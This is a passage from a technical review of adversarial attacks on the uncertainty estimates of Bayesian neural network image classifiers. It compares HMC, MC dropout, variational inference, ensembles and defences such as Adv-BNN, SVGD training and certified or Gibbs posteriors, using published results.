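No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked these methods under properly built attacks on the predicted label. The older evidence is weak. Vadera and colleagues found SGLD ensembles robust in 2020, but their attack used the wrong gradient. Gal and Smith did not test their ensemble of dropout networks against attacks on its uncertainty.

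Some recent studies compare many approximations without an attacker. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compares nine methods on sleep scoring, which is identifying sleep stages from recordings of the body. The methods include a last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG, SGLD and deep ensembles. All but two of the nine start from the same trained MAP network, which removes many of the confounds in the HMC comparison. Applying PGD+ to networks prepared this way would be a fairly simple experiment. The results under distribution shift can't replace that experiment, because an attacker searches for the inputs on which a method's uncertainty fails.

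Stochastic-gradient samplers may be particularly weak under strong attack because their samples are often too alike, which affects their uncertainty estimates, as Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. They write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which helps the sampler explore more of the weight space without running several chains. They tested the method on image classification, including images from outside the training distribution, and compared it with HMC. More varied samples should make it harder for an attacker to make them all predict the same wrong label, but this needs to be tested with PGD+.

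Other studies use strong attacks but don't compare inference methods. Arce and colleagues tested their defences on networks trained by variational inference. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* includes attacks on a variational network and on a deep ensemble, but these raise or lower the entropy instead of changing the label, and the paper doesn't rank the two models.

Training on attacked images may matter more than the choice of approximation. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports results for an ordinary WideResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10. Under 100 steps of PGD, it classified 54.4% of the attacked images correctly. Its average error rate on the images it kept, across all rejection rates, was 23.6%, or an ASA of about 76%. Random rejection would have given an ASA of 54.4%, so the network's uncertainty was useful even though every test image had been attacked.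 The scores are not directly comparable with those of Feng and colleagues, because the architecture and test set differ and the attack lacked PGD+'s second stage. But on CIFAR-10, none of the three Bayesian approximations did better than random rejection under PGD.

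## What happens when the attacker targets the uncertainty itself?

Small perturbations can raise a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty on ordinary images, or lower it on images unlike anything in its training data. Either attack can do harm without changing the predicted label, because many systems use uncertainty to decide which cases to reject or pass to a person. In the one comparison that included HMC, it withstood this kind of attack much better than MC dropout, mean-field inference or FSVI, but rejecting images based on HMC's uncertainty still worked slightly worse than rejecting them at random.

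### Three aims and the people they harm

Let H(x) be the total uncertainty for input x. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the size limit that meets one of these objectives:

| Aim | Objective | Result if the system rejects or defers unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Make the network unsure about an ordinary input | Maximise H(x + δ) | A user loses a service that would have worked, or a reviewer gets needless work |
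| Make it sure of a wrong answer | Minimise H(x + δ) while keeping the label wrong | The system acts on an error that a reviewer might have caught |
| Make it sure about an input of an unknown kind | Minimise H(x + δ) | The system acts on an input for which no label is right |

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call attacks that raise uncertainty underconfidence attacks and those that lower it overconfidence attacks. They illustrate underconfidence attacks with a doctor who uses uncertainty to decide which parts of a computer-drawn tumour outline to check more closely. High uncertainty everywhere wastes the doctor's time. They illustrate overconfidence attacks with a crowd-counting system for police. The system may count too few people in bad light, and if an attacker has lowered its uncertainty, officers may trust the count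 and miss a dangerous crush.

Underconfidence attacks can also let errors through indirectly. Suppose a clinic's system defers 50 of 1,000 scans a day to doctors, which is the most they can check. If an attacker makes another 100 ordinary scans look uncertain, the clinic has to raise the uncertainty threshold for deferral, and some scans that really are unclear will then go unchecked.

Lowering uncertainty on a foreign image is simpler than making the network sure of a wrong answer. With two classes, let z be the log-odds of the first class and p its probability. The slope of total uncertainty is then

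dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Uncertainty therefore falls as z moves away from zero in either direction. For a familiar image, one direction leads to the correct label, so PGD+ first has to push the image across the class boundary. A foreign image has no correct label, so the attacker can lower the uncertainty from the start by moving the image towards whichever class is nearer.

### Hiding foreign images

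Feng and colleagues tested the third aim on the networks they had used for detecting attacks. Half of each test set came from the dataset the network was trained to classify and half from a foreign one, such as clothing images for a digit classifier. They perturbed only the foreign images, using FGSM and 40-step PGD to lower total uncertainty. Any label the network gives a foreign image counts as wrong, so ASA can range from about 15.3% to 84.7%, and random rejection gives an ASA of about 50%. The table gives ASA in percent for the small CNN on MNIST and FashionMNIST and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

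| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| MC dropout | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 | 77.1 | 40.5 | 21.4 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| Mean-field | 83.9 | 48.2 | 18.0 | 75.3 | 46.5 | 16.8 | 79.2 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
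| FSVI | 84.1 | 60.0 | 15.5 | 76.8 | 28.9 | 15.2 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods fell to about the lowest possible score under PGD. At that score, the system rejects practically every photograph of an animal or vehicle before it rejects any house number. A user who discarded the more uncertain half of the images would keep only house numbers, each with a confident label such as "frog" or "truck".

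Without an attack, the four methods did almost equally well on MNIST. Under PGD, HMC led MC dropout, the next best method, by 27 percentage points. FSVI had the highest score on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without an attack and the lowest on every dataset under PGD, although the differences on CIFAR-10 under PGD are too small to matter. An ordinary benchmark for semantic shift detection is therefore little help in choosing an approximation if someone may tamper with the inputs. As in the adversarial detection test, Gaussian noise of comparable size did little harm, changing no score by more than about three points.

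HMC still scores slightly below random rejection under PGD. The shortfall on MNIST is 2.8 points with an error margin of 2.1, so it could be chance, but on FashionMNIST it is 4.9 points with a margin of 1.5. The earlier doubts about HMC's training data and network size apply here too.

Feng and colleagues state that FGSM was too weak to make the detectors accept foreign images over in-distribution ones. That is roughly true on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on FashionMNIST three of the four methods scored below 50% after this single-step attack, with FSVI at 28.9%.

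Hiding foreign images also did more damage than hiding misclassified familiar ones with PGD+. ASA was lower in ten of the eleven combinations of method and dataset, all except HMC on FashionMNIST. Feng and colleagues could have lowered the scores further by also raising the uncertainty of the familiar images, but they considered attacking the foreign images sufficient.

### Dropout against deep ensembles

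The comparison by Feng and colleagues left out deep ensembles, which many practitioners prefer. Ledda and colleagues had attacked five-member ensembles and MC dropout a year earlier, using ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers trained on CIFAR-10. They tested only overconfidence attacks, with 150 PGD steps, 30 weight samples per step for the dropout networks and limits from 1/255 to 8/255. They tried three objectives:

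- The minimum variance attack makes the samples' predictions as similar as possible.
- The auto-target attack raises the average probability of the most likely wrong class.
- The stabilising attack raises the average probability of whichever class the network already favours, right or wrong.

The minimum variance attack cannot remove uncertainty that all the samples share, as when every sample gives (0.5, 0.5), but the stabilising attack can. In the experiments, the stabilising attack reduced variance and entropy more than the other two attacks. Neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed either attack.

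The auto-target attack started slowly because uncertainty rises while an image crosses the class boundary. Its measured effect also depended on which image the attack software saved. Software that saves an image as soon as the network mislabels it will often save one near the boundary, where uncertainty is high. When Ledda and colleagues saved the image with the lowest uncertainty instead, they got a steady fall in uncertainty. So a detector could look effective only because the attack stopped too early.

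Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that the ensembles were the least robust method and MC dropout the most. At a limit of 8/255, the variance of the ensemble's predictions fell to around 10⁻⁶, compared with around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. This gap may not matter in practice, because even a variance of 10⁻⁴ is a standard deviation of only about 0.01 in the predicted probabilities, so a system would probably accept the image in either case.

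The test with foreign images is better evidence. It mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, and the attack perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images. As the perturbation limit grew, the detectors began to reject familiar images before foreign ones. At 8/255, the stabilising attack completely defeated the ensembles and the networks that used dropout only at test time. Networks trained with dropout held up better, particularly against the minimum variance attack.

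The ensemble might be weak because the attacker can target it precisely, rather than because its uncertainty estimates are poor. It has five fixed members, so the attacker can calculate the gradient of the defender's exact prediction. With MC dropout, the defender samples sub-networks that the attacker has not seen. Fixing the dropout samples in advance and letting the attacker use them could separate the two explanations. Testing larger ensembles, which Ledda and colleagues expect to be more robust, could also help.

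### Reversing the ranking without changing a label

The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) combines the first two aims. Without changing any predicted label, it raises the network's uncertainty on images it classifies correctly and lowers it on images it misclassifies, so that the network is most confident in its wrong predictions.

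A classifier with 80% accuracy shows how much damage this can do. If it rejects its errors first, its ASA is

0.8 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 97.9%

If it rejects its correct answers first, its ASA is

0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = 47.8%

An attacker could in principle move the network from the first figure to the second without changing its accuracy.

One of their examples is a lender that uses a network to assess loan applications. After the attack, the lender would be confident about applicants it had wrongly judged safe and unsure about many it had judged correctly. It would lose money on the first group and turn away or delay the second.

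The attacker needs to know whether the network's answer is correct before choosing whether to raise or lower its uncertainty. Feng and colleagues point out that true labels may be hard to get, and PGD+ does not need them. An attacker could also use labels from a more accurate network. Those labels would have to be right where the target network is wrong, because an attacker who mistakes an error for a correct answer raises the error's uncertainty, which helps the defender.

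Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack damaged the confidence scores of single networks, deep ensembles and MC dropout without changing their accuracy. Larger ensembles were more resilient. This result is compatible with Ledda and colleagues' poor results for ensembles, because they tried only one ensemble size.

### Steering any expectation, or the whole prediction

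Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua set out a more general approach in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. It covers regression as well as classification and requires only samples from the posterior predictive. They describe two families of attack.

The first targets a single expected value. The attacker chooses a function g of the input and the output, with posterior predictive average μ(x′) = E[g(x′, y)] at the altered input x′, and tries to move this average to a target G*:

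minimise ‖μ(x′) − G*‖²

To make a digit classifier unsure, for example, g turns the label into a list of ten numbers with a 1 for the correct position and 0 elsewhere. Its average is the list of class probabilities, and the attacker sets the target to 0.1 for each class. The gradient of the objective is

2(μ(x′) − G*) · ∇μ(x′)

which is a product of two averages. If the attacker estimated both from the same samples, their errors would be correlated and the product would be biased. Separate sets of samples for the two factors remove this bias.

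The second family of attacks moves the whole predictive distribution towards a target distribution π_A by minimising KL(π_A ‖ p(y | x′, D)). For regression, the target might be a bell curve with the same mean as the original prediction and four times the variance. The gradient of this objective is

−E_{y∼π_A} [ E_w ∇p(y | x′, w) / E_w p(y | x′, w) ]

where E_w is the average over the posterior. Here separate sets of samples are not enough, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages.

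Suppose half of the weight samples give the target class a probability of 0.9, with a slope of +0.18 for some pixel, and the other half give it 0.1, with a slope of −0.09. The average probability is 0.5 and the average slope is 0.045, so the correct gradient of the log-probability is 0.045/0.5 = +0.09. The table shows the average result when the attacker estimates this ratio from a few samples at a time.

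| Samples per estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +0.01 |
| 8 | +0.06 |
| Unlimited | +0.09 |

With one or two samples per estimate, the attacker on average moves the pixel the wrong way, and repeating the estimate many times does not remove this bias. The one-sample estimate is the same plain average of gradients that weakened several earlier tests of Bayesian networks. The bias disappears if all samples agree, so it is probably larger for approximations whose samples vary more.

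Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a multilevel Monte Carlo method. They write the correct gradient as the small-sample estimate plus a series of corrections, one for each doubling of the number of samples. In the example, the corrections are +0.22, +0.14, +0.05 and so on. Calculating all of them would take forever, so at each step the attacker:

1. picks one or more terms of the series at random, with low probabilities for those that need many samples;
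2. estimates each chosen term by comparing the result from the full set of samples with the average result from its two halves;
3. divides by the probability of having picked that term, so that rarely chosen terms count for more.

The average over many steps then equals the correct gradient. If each term is 2^−1.5 times as probable as the one before, the expected number of samples per term is about 2.2 times the smallest number. Feng and colleagues use ten samples per step, which leaves some of this bias. The bias evidently did not stop the attack from working on the variational methods, but it could have weakened the attack on HMC.

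### Raising uncertainty and lowering it

Arce and colleagues tested both families on a small variational network for MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten units each and about 8,000 weights and biases in total. Its approximate posterior was a Gaussian with some correlations between weights. The foreign images came from notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in the style of MNIST. The attacks raised the network's entropy on digits and lowered it on letters.

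They limited perturbations by the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. At a limit of 0.5, raising the entropy of the digits left the network almost unable to tell them from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but at the same limit it nearly removed the difference between the two groups. On an even mixture of digits and letters, accuracy on the images that weren't rejected fell sharply at every rejection rate. The two families of attack did about equally well on letters, but the attack on the whole distribution was better at raising the entropy of digits.

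These perturbations were much smaller than those of Feng and colleagues. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of only 0.018 per pixel when spread evenly over 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.3, the maximum-norm limit used for MNIST above, gives an L2 size of 8.4. The two studies can't be compared directly, but they suggest that the difficulty of hiding foreign images mostly disappears when the attacker can make larger changes.

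Raising uncertainty may be easier than lowering it because a little disagreement among weight samples is enough. If 100 samples confidently agree on a digit and an attack switches ten of them to another label, total uncertainty rises from nearly zero to 0.325 nats. To lower a letter's uncertainty to the same level, the attacker has to make about 90 of the 100 samples agree.

More training data also makes the uncertainty harder to raise. In a linear regression with two inputs and 1,000 training points, Arce and colleagues could not raise the predictive variance even with a perturbation of size 2. With their prior and noise variances of 1, the predictive variance at an input x is roughly 1 + ‖x‖²/(n + 1) after n training points. Quadrupling it requires an input about 55 units from the origin if n is 1,000, but only about 6 if n is 10. With ten points, most attacks moved the input away from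 the training data. Extra data protects a classifier less than a regression model, because an attacker can also raise the classifier's uncertainty by moving an image towards a class boundary.

An attacker may not need full knowledge of the network. When predicting wine quality, attacks on the whole predictive distribution worked nearly as well when the attacker did not know the network's architecture or had only a third of the training data. But in the linear regression, an attacker with a different sample of data and the wrong prior failed to raise the uncertainty at any size tested.

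### Does the inference method matter?

The four studies tested different methods with different aims, so they do not give one ranking.

| Study | Aim on images | Methods tested | Finding about inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Lower uncertainty on foreign images | HMC, MC dropout, mean-field, FSVI | HMC clearly best on small networks; no useful difference between the others on CIFAR-10 |
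| Ledda and colleagues | Lower uncertainty on familiar and foreign images | MC dropout, deep ensembles of five, one method without weight samples | Dropout most robust, ensembles least |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Raise it on correct answers, lower it on errors | Single networks, deep ensembles, MC dropout | All damaged; larger ensembles more resilient |
| Arce and colleagues | Raise it on digits, lower it on letters | One variational network, with a separate test of a deep ensemble | No comparison between methods |

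In their main MNIST experiment, Arce and colleagues attacked only networks trained by variational inference. The results support their conclusion that these networks are vulnerable, but can't show whether variational inference caused the vulnerability. In a supplementary test, they treated the members of a deep ensemble as posterior samples and attacked the average entropy with almost the same algorithm, but they report the result only as a plot.

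Arce and colleagues also used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC, for the wine problem. The network had one hidden layer of three units, small enough for accurate sampling. A perturbation of size 0.7 raised the predicted probability that a wine would score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9 and also increased the predictive variance. Sampling did not protect this network, but they did not test the same attack on any other approximation.

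None of the studies compared HMC with a deep ensemble, and none compared several posterior approximations under an attack that only raises uncertainty. Better inference could be a disadvantage against that attack. In the earlier example with 100 black pixels, brightening them all leaves the predicted label correct but raises the total uncertainty under the exact posterior. It does not change the uncertainty of the MAP solution. An attacker can therefore get ordinary images rejected by exploiting the same disagreement within the posterior that helps a Bayesian network flag suspicious ones.

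## Can training or formal verification make the uncertainty reliable?

Training on attacked images makes Bayesian networks more accurate under attack, but there is little evidence that it makes their uncertainty more reliable. Some training methods even reduce the disagreement between weight samples that is supposed to reveal an attack. Formal verification can prove limits on how much an attacker can change a prediction, and therefore its uncertainty, but the guarantees published for CIFAR-10 in 2021 covered perturbations only an eighth of the usual size.

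Feng and colleagues consider adversarial training the only empirical defence whose results have lasted. They also cite a proof that one could turn a reliable detector of adversarial examples into a robust classifier, though this would take a great deal of computation. Reliable uncertainty under attack may therefore be about as hard to achieve as robust accuracy.

### Putting attacked images into the ELBO

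Mean-field variational inference maximises the ELBO, which for training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ is

Σ E_q[ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, replaced each training image with its worst perturbed version within the limit ε:

Σ min over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of E_q[ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ, w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

In each training step, PGD first searches for a perturbation that lowers the expected log-likelihood, drawing new weights at every step of the search. Bayes by Backprop then updates the weights' means and standard deviations on the attacked images, with the usual penalty for departing from the prior.

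Ordinary adversarial training flattens the loss around the training images, because the attacked loss for a small perturbation is roughly the clean loss plus a term proportional to the size of the clean loss's gradient. On complex data such as CIFAR-10, the loss can remain steep around test images. Liu and colleagues hoped that random weights would fix this.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied the KL penalty by a factor α between 0 and 1, because the full penalty can be too strong for a small dataset or a large model. Dividing the objective by α shows that this is equivalent to keeping the full penalty and counting every training image 1/α times. In the earlier linear model with one weight, the posterior variance after 100 observations is 1/101. With α = 0.1, it falls to 1/1001. They suggest lowering α to recover accuracy on clean images, which would also lower the network's estimated epistemic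 uncertainty.

With a limit of 0.035, Adv-BNN had a robust accuracy of 45.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. On STL-10, which has larger photographs and only 5,000 training images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.4%. Variational inference without adversarial training gave no protection. Liu and colleagues reported this failure in 2018, before the 2021 thesis that Feng and colleagues describe as the first negative evidence on Bayesian networks.

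### What happened when the attack averaged its gradients

The attack on Adv-BNN used one weight sample per step. Liu and colleagues expected the noise to cancel over many steps, and found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy. But the noise may not cancel if each step uses only the gradient's sign, as in the version of PGD they write out. Suppose a pixel's gradient is −1 for 60% of weight samples and +5 for the other 40%. The average is +1.4, but 60% of the steps move the pixel in the wrong direction, so extra steps only push it further that way.

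Zimmermann's *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) strengthened the attack by averaging the gradients of several weight samples at each step. The test covered only STL-10 because of problems in the published code. Zimmermann also retuned ordinary adversarial training and trained a new Adv-BNN on images from the stronger attack. The table gives accuracy in percent after 150 attack steps.

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.035, one sample | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, one sample | ε = 0.07, averaged |
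|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

At the smaller limit, Adv-BNN's ten-point lead disappeared. The stronger attack removed about seven points, and the better-tuned baseline removed the other three. The retrained Adv-BNN was slightly ahead of the ordinary network, but Zimmermann thinks the choice of training settings could explain the difference. Even these figures may be too high, because the attack followed the plain average of the gradients instead of the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction.

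Neither paper reports entropy, NLL or selective accuracy, so their results are about accuracy only.

### Several modes, and a penalty on changes in uncertainty

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, argue that mode collapse limits Adv-BNN, because all the weight samples come from one mode and share its weaknesses. A mean-field Gaussian has only one mode however it is trained, so adversarial training cannot be the sole cause of the collapse.

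They use Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains n complete networks, or particles, side by side. Particle θᵢ moves against

Σⱼ [k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇ℓ(θⱼ) − (γ/n) ∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ)]

where ℓ is the loss on attacked images, both gradients are with respect to θⱼ, and the kernel k is close to 1 for similar particles and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term lets nearby particles share their gradients. The second pushes particles apart, with a strength set by γ. The result resembles a deep ensemble whose members repel each other.

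Their other change concerns information gain, which is the same quantity as the mutual information used to measure epistemic uncertainty. They add a penalty

λ |I(clean image) − I(attacked image)|

to the loss. The reasoning is that a robust network should learn the same amount from an image whether or not someone has perturbed it.

This penalty works against using uncertainty to detect attacks. It raises the loss when the particles agree on a clean image but disagree once it is attacked. The cross-entropy loss still encourages the correct label, so training may remove the disagreement by making every particle predict that label. But when an attack succeeds anyway, the network has learned to keep its epistemic uncertainty at the level of the clean image. Doan and colleagues note that the penalty alone would be smallest if all the particles were identical, so they combine it with SVGD.

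They separated the two changes on STL-10, using an attack that averages gradients:

| Training method | No attack | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with Bayes by Backprop | 59.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| Adversarial training with SVGD | 63.6% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
| The same with the information-gain penalty | 64.3% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

At the smaller limit, changing the inference method added about 5 points of accuracy and the penalty added about 12. On CIFAR-10 at this limit, the full method had 50.2% accuracy and Adv-BNN had 37.7%.

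Part of the gain from SVGD may come from a weaker attack. Images that reduced one particle's accuracy to zero left the others fairly accurate, and this kind of disagreement makes the plain average of the particles' gradients less reliable. Doan and colleagues checked for masked gradients with the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients. It was much less effective than PGD, leaving 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This rules out masking severe enough to make Square the stronger attack, but a PGD attack on the averaged prediction could still be stronger than both.

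Their theorem gives no real support for the penalty. It bounds the gap between the clean and attacked error rates by

1 − E[exp(r − λ |difference in information gain|)]

where r measures how well the attacked predictions match the clean ones. The bound holds for every λ ≥ 0. Since the subtracted term is never negative, the bound is tightest at λ = 0, where information gain drops out altogether. The case for the penalty therefore rests on the experiments.

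### Training on a guaranteed worst case

An attack finds a bad perturbation, but there may be a worse one. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, train instead on a bound that covers every perturbation within the limit. In the simplest version, they replace the likelihood of a label y with

λ p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) min over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of p(y | x′, w)

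so a weight setting scores well only if it is accurate on the clean image and everywhere near it. The minimum is hard to compute, but interval bound propagation gives a safe lower limit. It passes a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, then its outputs before the activation function have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the layer's weights and b its biases.

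For example, take a unit with weights 2 and −1, no bias and two inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The midpoint of its output is 0.5 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If this output is the log-odds of the correct class, the probability of that class is at least about 0.55 for every permitted input. With ten classes, the lower bound on that probability is calculated from the lowest possible output for the correct class and the highest for each of the others.

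Interval propagation can give ranges that are much too wide because it ignores dependencies between units. If two units both equal the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval propagation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Training on the bound favours networks for which the bound is reasonably tight.

Wicker and colleagues use a separate worst case for each weight setting, whereas the attacker in Adv-BNN chooses one perturbation against the average over q. Their new likelihood therefore depends only on the weights and the data, so they can combine it with HMC, Bayes by Backprop, SWAG, VOGN and NoisyAdam. They certified accuracies of up to 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST with perturbations limited to 0.1, and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1/255. The largest perturbation they could certify was twice as large as with the standard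 likelihood. The mistakes that Feng and colleagues found in the paper's attack code do not affect these figures, because certification does not involve an attack.

Wicker and colleagues also saw better calibrated uncertainty on images from outside the training distribution, but they describe this comparison as qualitative.

### Is the result still a posterior?

Feng and colleagues object that these methods are no longer approximate Bayesian inference. The gap between the ordinary ELBO and ln p(D) is KL(q ‖ p(w | D)), but replacing the training images changes it. For Adv-BNN with α = 1, the gap becomes

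KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) + (expected log-likelihood of the clean images − that of the attacked images)

Training therefore trades off closeness to the original posterior against robustness. The resulting q may be useful, but we can't interpret its spread as the uncertainty that Bayes' rule assigns under the original model. Feng et al. make the same criticism of Doan et al. and Wicker et al.

Wicker and colleagues would reply that they have changed the model, and that inference in the new model is still Bayesian. They state that their robust likelihood is a well-defined probability, but the probabilities it gives to the possible labels do not generally add up to 1. For example, if the probability of the first of two classes ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across the permitted region, its minimum is 0.6 and the other class's minimum is 0.1, which gives a total of 0.7.

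Generalised Bayesian inference offers a better reply because it does not need a likelihood. The ordinary posterior maximises the ELBO over all distributions. If any other loss L(w) replaces −ln p(D | w) in the ELBO, the maximiser is the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to exp(−L(w)) p(w). This posterior gives HMC and variational inference a definite target. The robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues fits this scheme directly. Adv-BNN fits less neatly because its attacked images depend on q, so its loss is not a fixed function of the weights.

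Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, work this out for linear models. An attacker who moves x by a distance of at most δ can change the prediction wᵀx by at most δ‖w‖, and will choose the direction that increases the error. With noise variance σ², the worst-case loss is therefore

Σ (|yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ| + δ‖w‖)² / (2σ²)

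plus a constant. No search for attacks is necessary. Sabanayagam and colleagues use this loss to define a robust posterior, and they prove bounds on its expected loss on new data, both clean and attacked. The attacker's limit at test time may differ from the one used in training. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, the robust posterior withstood attacks better than the ordinary one.

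A Gibbs posterior provides a target for inference, but its spread need not match the errors that an attack causes. Suppose the true weight is 1, the noise variance and prior variance are 1, and there are 100 observations at x = 1. The ordinary posterior has a mean of about 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With δ = 0.3, the robust posterior typically centres on about 0.73, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The model becomes more robust by responding less to its input, without becoming more uncertain.

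The earlier *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) alternates between sampling weights that lower the loss L and sampling attacked data that raise it. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution of weights and data has both sampling rules as its conditionals. One rule contains exp(−L) and the other exp(+L), but the conditionals of a joint distribution would need L to have the same sign in both. The sampler may still produce robust networks, but it does not sample from a valid posterior.

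### Treating the attacker as a source of noise

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce and colleagues assume that the defender does not know exactly what the attacker will do. They model the attacker as a channel p(x′ | x, w), a probability distribution over the altered image x′ given the clean image x and the weights w. The channel can be Gaussian noise, a gradient attack with noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a neural network trained to produce perturbations.

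Their framework offers two defences. The reactive defence trains an ordinary Bayesian network. At test time, it compares the incoming image with stored training images, works out which of them the attacker might have started from, and averages the network's predictions for those images. One version counts all weight samples equally, while the other gives more influence to those that better explain the observed image.

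The proactive defence puts the channel into training and uses the likelihood

p(y | x, w) = E over x′ of p(y | x′, w)

The ELBO then contains the logarithm of an average, which is hard to estimate, so the method maximises a lower bound that averages the logarithms instead. If the channel always picks the worst perturbation and a single weight setting replaces the posterior, the method reduces to standard adversarial training.

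This likelihood sums to 1 over the labels only if the channel does not depend on the label. The gradient attacks and the learned attacker in the experiments use the true label, so this likelihood has the same problem as Wicker and colleagues' likelihood. The trained distribution is again easier to justify as a Gibbs posterior.

The MNIST experiments used mean-field inference on a small convolutional network, with perturbations of L2 size up to 2. A perturbation of size 2 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by 0.07, far less than the maximum-norm limit of 0.3 in Feng and colleagues' tests. The mixture defence trained on noisy images 40% of the time and on one-step attacks with three different objectives the other 60%. The learned-attacker defence used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. "PGD, then entropy" is the variant of PGD+ that finishes by raising entropy, which makes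 it weaker than the original.

| Network | Accuracy: clean | PGD | Raise entropy | PGD, then entropy | NLL: clean | PGD | Raise entropy | PGD, then entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 6% | 89% | 53% | 0.12 | 16.33 | 0.41 | 3.02 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 60% | 2.82 | 14.90 | 3.24 | 5.54 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% | 87% | 0.22 | 2.88 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
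| Learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 93% | 83% | 0.38 | 4.64 | 0.81 | 1.89 |
| Reactive, equal weights | 87% | 77% | 86% | 85% | 10.18 | 10.71 | 9.69 | 10.28 |
| Reactive, adaptive weights | 89% | 81% | 88% | 84% | 3.46 | 4.10 | 3.38 | 3.68 |

The mixture defence raised accuracy under PGD from 6% to 70% without reducing accuracy on clean images. Its lead over standard adversarial training is less impressive than it looks, because that baseline was trained on one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST.

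The reactive defences kept the most accuracy under PGD but were very slow. The adaptive version took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary prediction. The proactive mixture defence roughly doubled the training time per batch but did not slow prediction at test time.

### Did the uncertainty improve, or only the accuracy?

NLL under PGD fell from 16.33 to 2.88 with the mixture defence, mainly because the network made fewer mistakes. Dividing NLL by the error rate gives an upper estimate of the NLL per error, which fell from 17.4 to 9.6. At these values, a typical mistake gave the correct label a probability of about 1 in 35 million without the defence and about 1 in 15,000 with it. The defended network's errors were less extreme but still far too confident for a user to notice.

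The probabilities on clean images seem to have become worse. The learned-attacker defence had the same accuracy as the undefended network, 96%, but three times the NLL. The mixture defence had slightly higher accuracy, but its NLL rose from 0.12 to 0.22. The variation between test sets is large enough that this rise could be chance. Under the attack that raises entropy, the mixture defence raised accuracy from 89% to 94% but did not improve NLL.

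The reactive defence with equal weights did worst by this measure, with an NLL of about 10 even without an attack. An NLL that high requires confident errors, since a completely smooth prediction, with 10% for every digit, would have an NLL of only 2.30. It therefore can't be explained by oversmoothing, which Arce and colleagues blame for the reactive defences' lower accuracy on clean images. The confident errors may arise because the method compares each test image with just 100 training images. If the assumed noise is small, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight, so the prediction puts almost all its probability on that image's label.

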